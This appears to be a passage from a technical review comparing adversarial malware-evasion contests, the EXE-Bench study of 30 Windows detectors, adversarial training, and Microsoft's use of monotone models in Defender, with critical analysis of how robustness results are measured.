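DREBIN, a standard linear detector, lost nearly all its ability to catch malware, while DeepTrust lost less than one percentage point. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues write that DeepTrust beat the next-best competitor by up to 217% on altered apps. This appears to be the ratio of the two scores, since 77.7 is 2.17 times 35.8, so the improvement would be 117%. Their figure of 266% for altered records is probably a ratio too.

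DeepTrust's result is evidence that a defense can detect malicious apps that were altered but still work, with few false alarms. But the organizers chose the attacks, and AME-AT also looked nearly immune until it faced a different attack. DeepTrust may have the same problem, because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute its success partly to hindering an attacker's step-by-step search, which a defense can do without removing its weaknesses. Apps altered to evade other detectors would be a good test, since preparing them does not require a search on DeepTrust itself.

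### Five contests compared

| Contest | Attacker's knowledge of the target | What attackers altered | Check of function | False-positive limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 challenge | none | import records, by addition only | none | none | best attack evaded the five defenses with 2.0% to 44.3% of files |
| AICS 2019 | none | records of calls made by running malware | none reported | none, as there were no benign files | winner's macro F1 fell from 88.3% to 63.0% |
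| Static evasion, 2019 | full | 50 Windows programs | sandbox | none | one team reports evading all three models with every file |
| Security evasion, 2020 | yes-or-no answers, plus a copy of one model | 50 Windows programs | sandbox, faulty for five days | 1% | evasion rates of 23%, 58% and 94% |
| ELSA, 2025 | features and confidence scores, in the records track | records in one track, apps in another | changes meant to preserve function | 1% | winner caught 78.3% of unaltered and 77.7% of altered apps |

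Attackers' freedom to change files seems to have mattered more than their knowledge of the target. The Brazilian team had full access to the detectors in 2019 and much less access to PEberus in 2020, but fully evaded detection both times. In the 2019 challenge, full access to NNNN would not have helped an attacker if NNNN was monotone.

The caps on false positives also make the defenses hard to compare. Every detector submitted to the 2019 challenge had a false-positive rate of roughly 10% to 20%, so all of them would have failed the 1% limit, at least at the thresholds their designers chose. No contest in the table tested a monotone detector by itself against working files at a low false-positive rate.

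### Thirty detectors under the same attacks

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) cite the account of the 2019 challenge among earlier robustness tests and criticize the field because each study uses different data and attack settings. They trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files, all from 2017 or earlier. They altered 5,000 malicious programs with automated attacks that rewrite unused parts of a file or insert new content, sometimes several megabytes. Each attack could make up to 500 queries. They also tested every altered file on all the other detectors.

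Their robustness score averages the detection rate over increasing amounts of change. If $DR_\epsilon$ is the detection rate when the attacker may change up to $\epsilon$ bytes, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} DR_\epsilon\,d\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest change that any attack made. A score of 1 means that the detector caught everything. A score of 0.5 could mean that it caught half the files throughout, or that it caught all of them up to half the maximum change and none beyond.

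The next table shows the EMBER trees and the five basic neural networks, except for one that performed poorly even on unaltered files.

| Detector | F1, files from the training period | F1, files from 2019 to 2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN, reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
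| ResNet18, treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The EMBER trees ranked first overall and detected almost all malware from the training period at a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. The contest's undefended network had a false-positive rate of about 10.8%. The difference suggests that much of the network's error came from using only imports and training on far fewer files, but the comparison is loose because the two tests used different malware.

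The EMBER trees were robust in EXE-Bench, but in the static evasion contests attackers got every file past one EMBER-based model in 2019 and 94% of working altered files past another in 2020. The models differed in training data and threshold, but differences in the attacks are a more likely reason. EXE-Bench used automated insertion and rewriting and excluded malware that was already packed, while contestants could reorganize the whole file. A high EXE-Bench score is therefore better evidence of robustness to additions, which the 2019 challenge tested, than of robustness to attackers who can hide a file's existing contents.

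BBDNN's score may be partly due to its reading only the beginning of a file. Ponte and colleagues point out that much of the inserted material could fall outside that part.

The other 24 detectors were versions of four of the five networks (all but ResNet18) with a provable guarantee against small changes. Under these larger attacks, the guarantee did not help BBDNN, whose robustness was 0.79 without it and between 0.45 and 0.62 with it. Ponte and colleagues lacked the computing power to attack the guaranteed versions directly, so they used only files prepared against other detectors. Those files still caused substantial losses. Like the success of GRAMS against AME-AT and RC, this is reason to doubt that attacks rarely transfer between defenses.

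None of the 30 detectors in EXE-Bench was monotone or adversarially trained, so it does not settle the contest's main comparison. Ponte and colleagues left out adversarial training because it is slow. The fastest published method for raw files had taken 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files. Adversarial training on import records avoids most of this time, because altering a record means flipping bits rather than rebuilding a program.

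The security company ReversingLabs gives the same reason for training one of its detectors on altered records. Its developers directly change selected features, such as indicators that appear only in harmless files, without having to create functional malware. This training can prepare a detector for changes that no attacker has yet made to a real file, but it does not protect against changes that the developers left out, such as hiding an import.

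Adversarial training has done well in some recent tests on working files, including the one by Gimenez and colleagues on Windows malware. *REPLICANT* (2026) covers Android malware and reports 379,680 attack evaluations, which it describes as the largest such study to date. It combines adversarial training with active learning, in which analysts label selected new files so the detector can keep up with changes in malware. The combination reportedly keeps the robustness of adversarial training and the performance over time of active learning. The 2019 challenge did not measure change over time, so it has no results to compare with the finding on performance over time.

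### Monotone models in a commercial product

CUJO AI uploaded ten of the original files from the 2020 contest to VirusTotal, along with the winning team's altered versions. On average, 79% of the commercial scanners flagged the originals and 62% flagged the altered versions. Some scanners flagged an altered file after missing the original, much as the defenses in the 2019 challenge did. Ten files are too few for a reliable estimate, and CUJO AI warns that VirusTotal is limited as a way to compare products.

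Microsoft reports that, following the work of Incer and colleagues, it added its first monotone models to the online service behind Defender antivirus in late 2018. It later had three in use. At least at first, these were logistic regression models, which add up weighted features much like the five-function detector does.

The monotone models run alongside ordinary ones. Microsoft says they catch less malware overall but find some that the ordinary models miss because it has harmless-looking features, such as LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers had signed with trusted certificates. A monotone model ignores the certificate and bases its score on the remaining evidence. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the three monotone models blocked malware that no other model caught.

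This supports the argument that a detector like NNNN can be useful despite its lower accuracy, and the proposal to combine it with an ordinary detector. But the combination keeps the guarantee only if an alarm from the monotone model is enough to block a file. Microsoft feeds its models' verdicts into another model that makes the final decision. If a low score from an ordinary model can outweigh the monotone model's alarm, an attacker may still benefit from adding harmless features.

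The figure of 200,000 devices does not measure robustness. It counts devices rather than distinct pieces of malware, so a few widespread attacks could account for most of it. It also leaves out malware that every model missed, including any in which malware writers had hidden the incriminating features. Microsoft gives no false-positive rate for the monotone models to compare with NNNN's.
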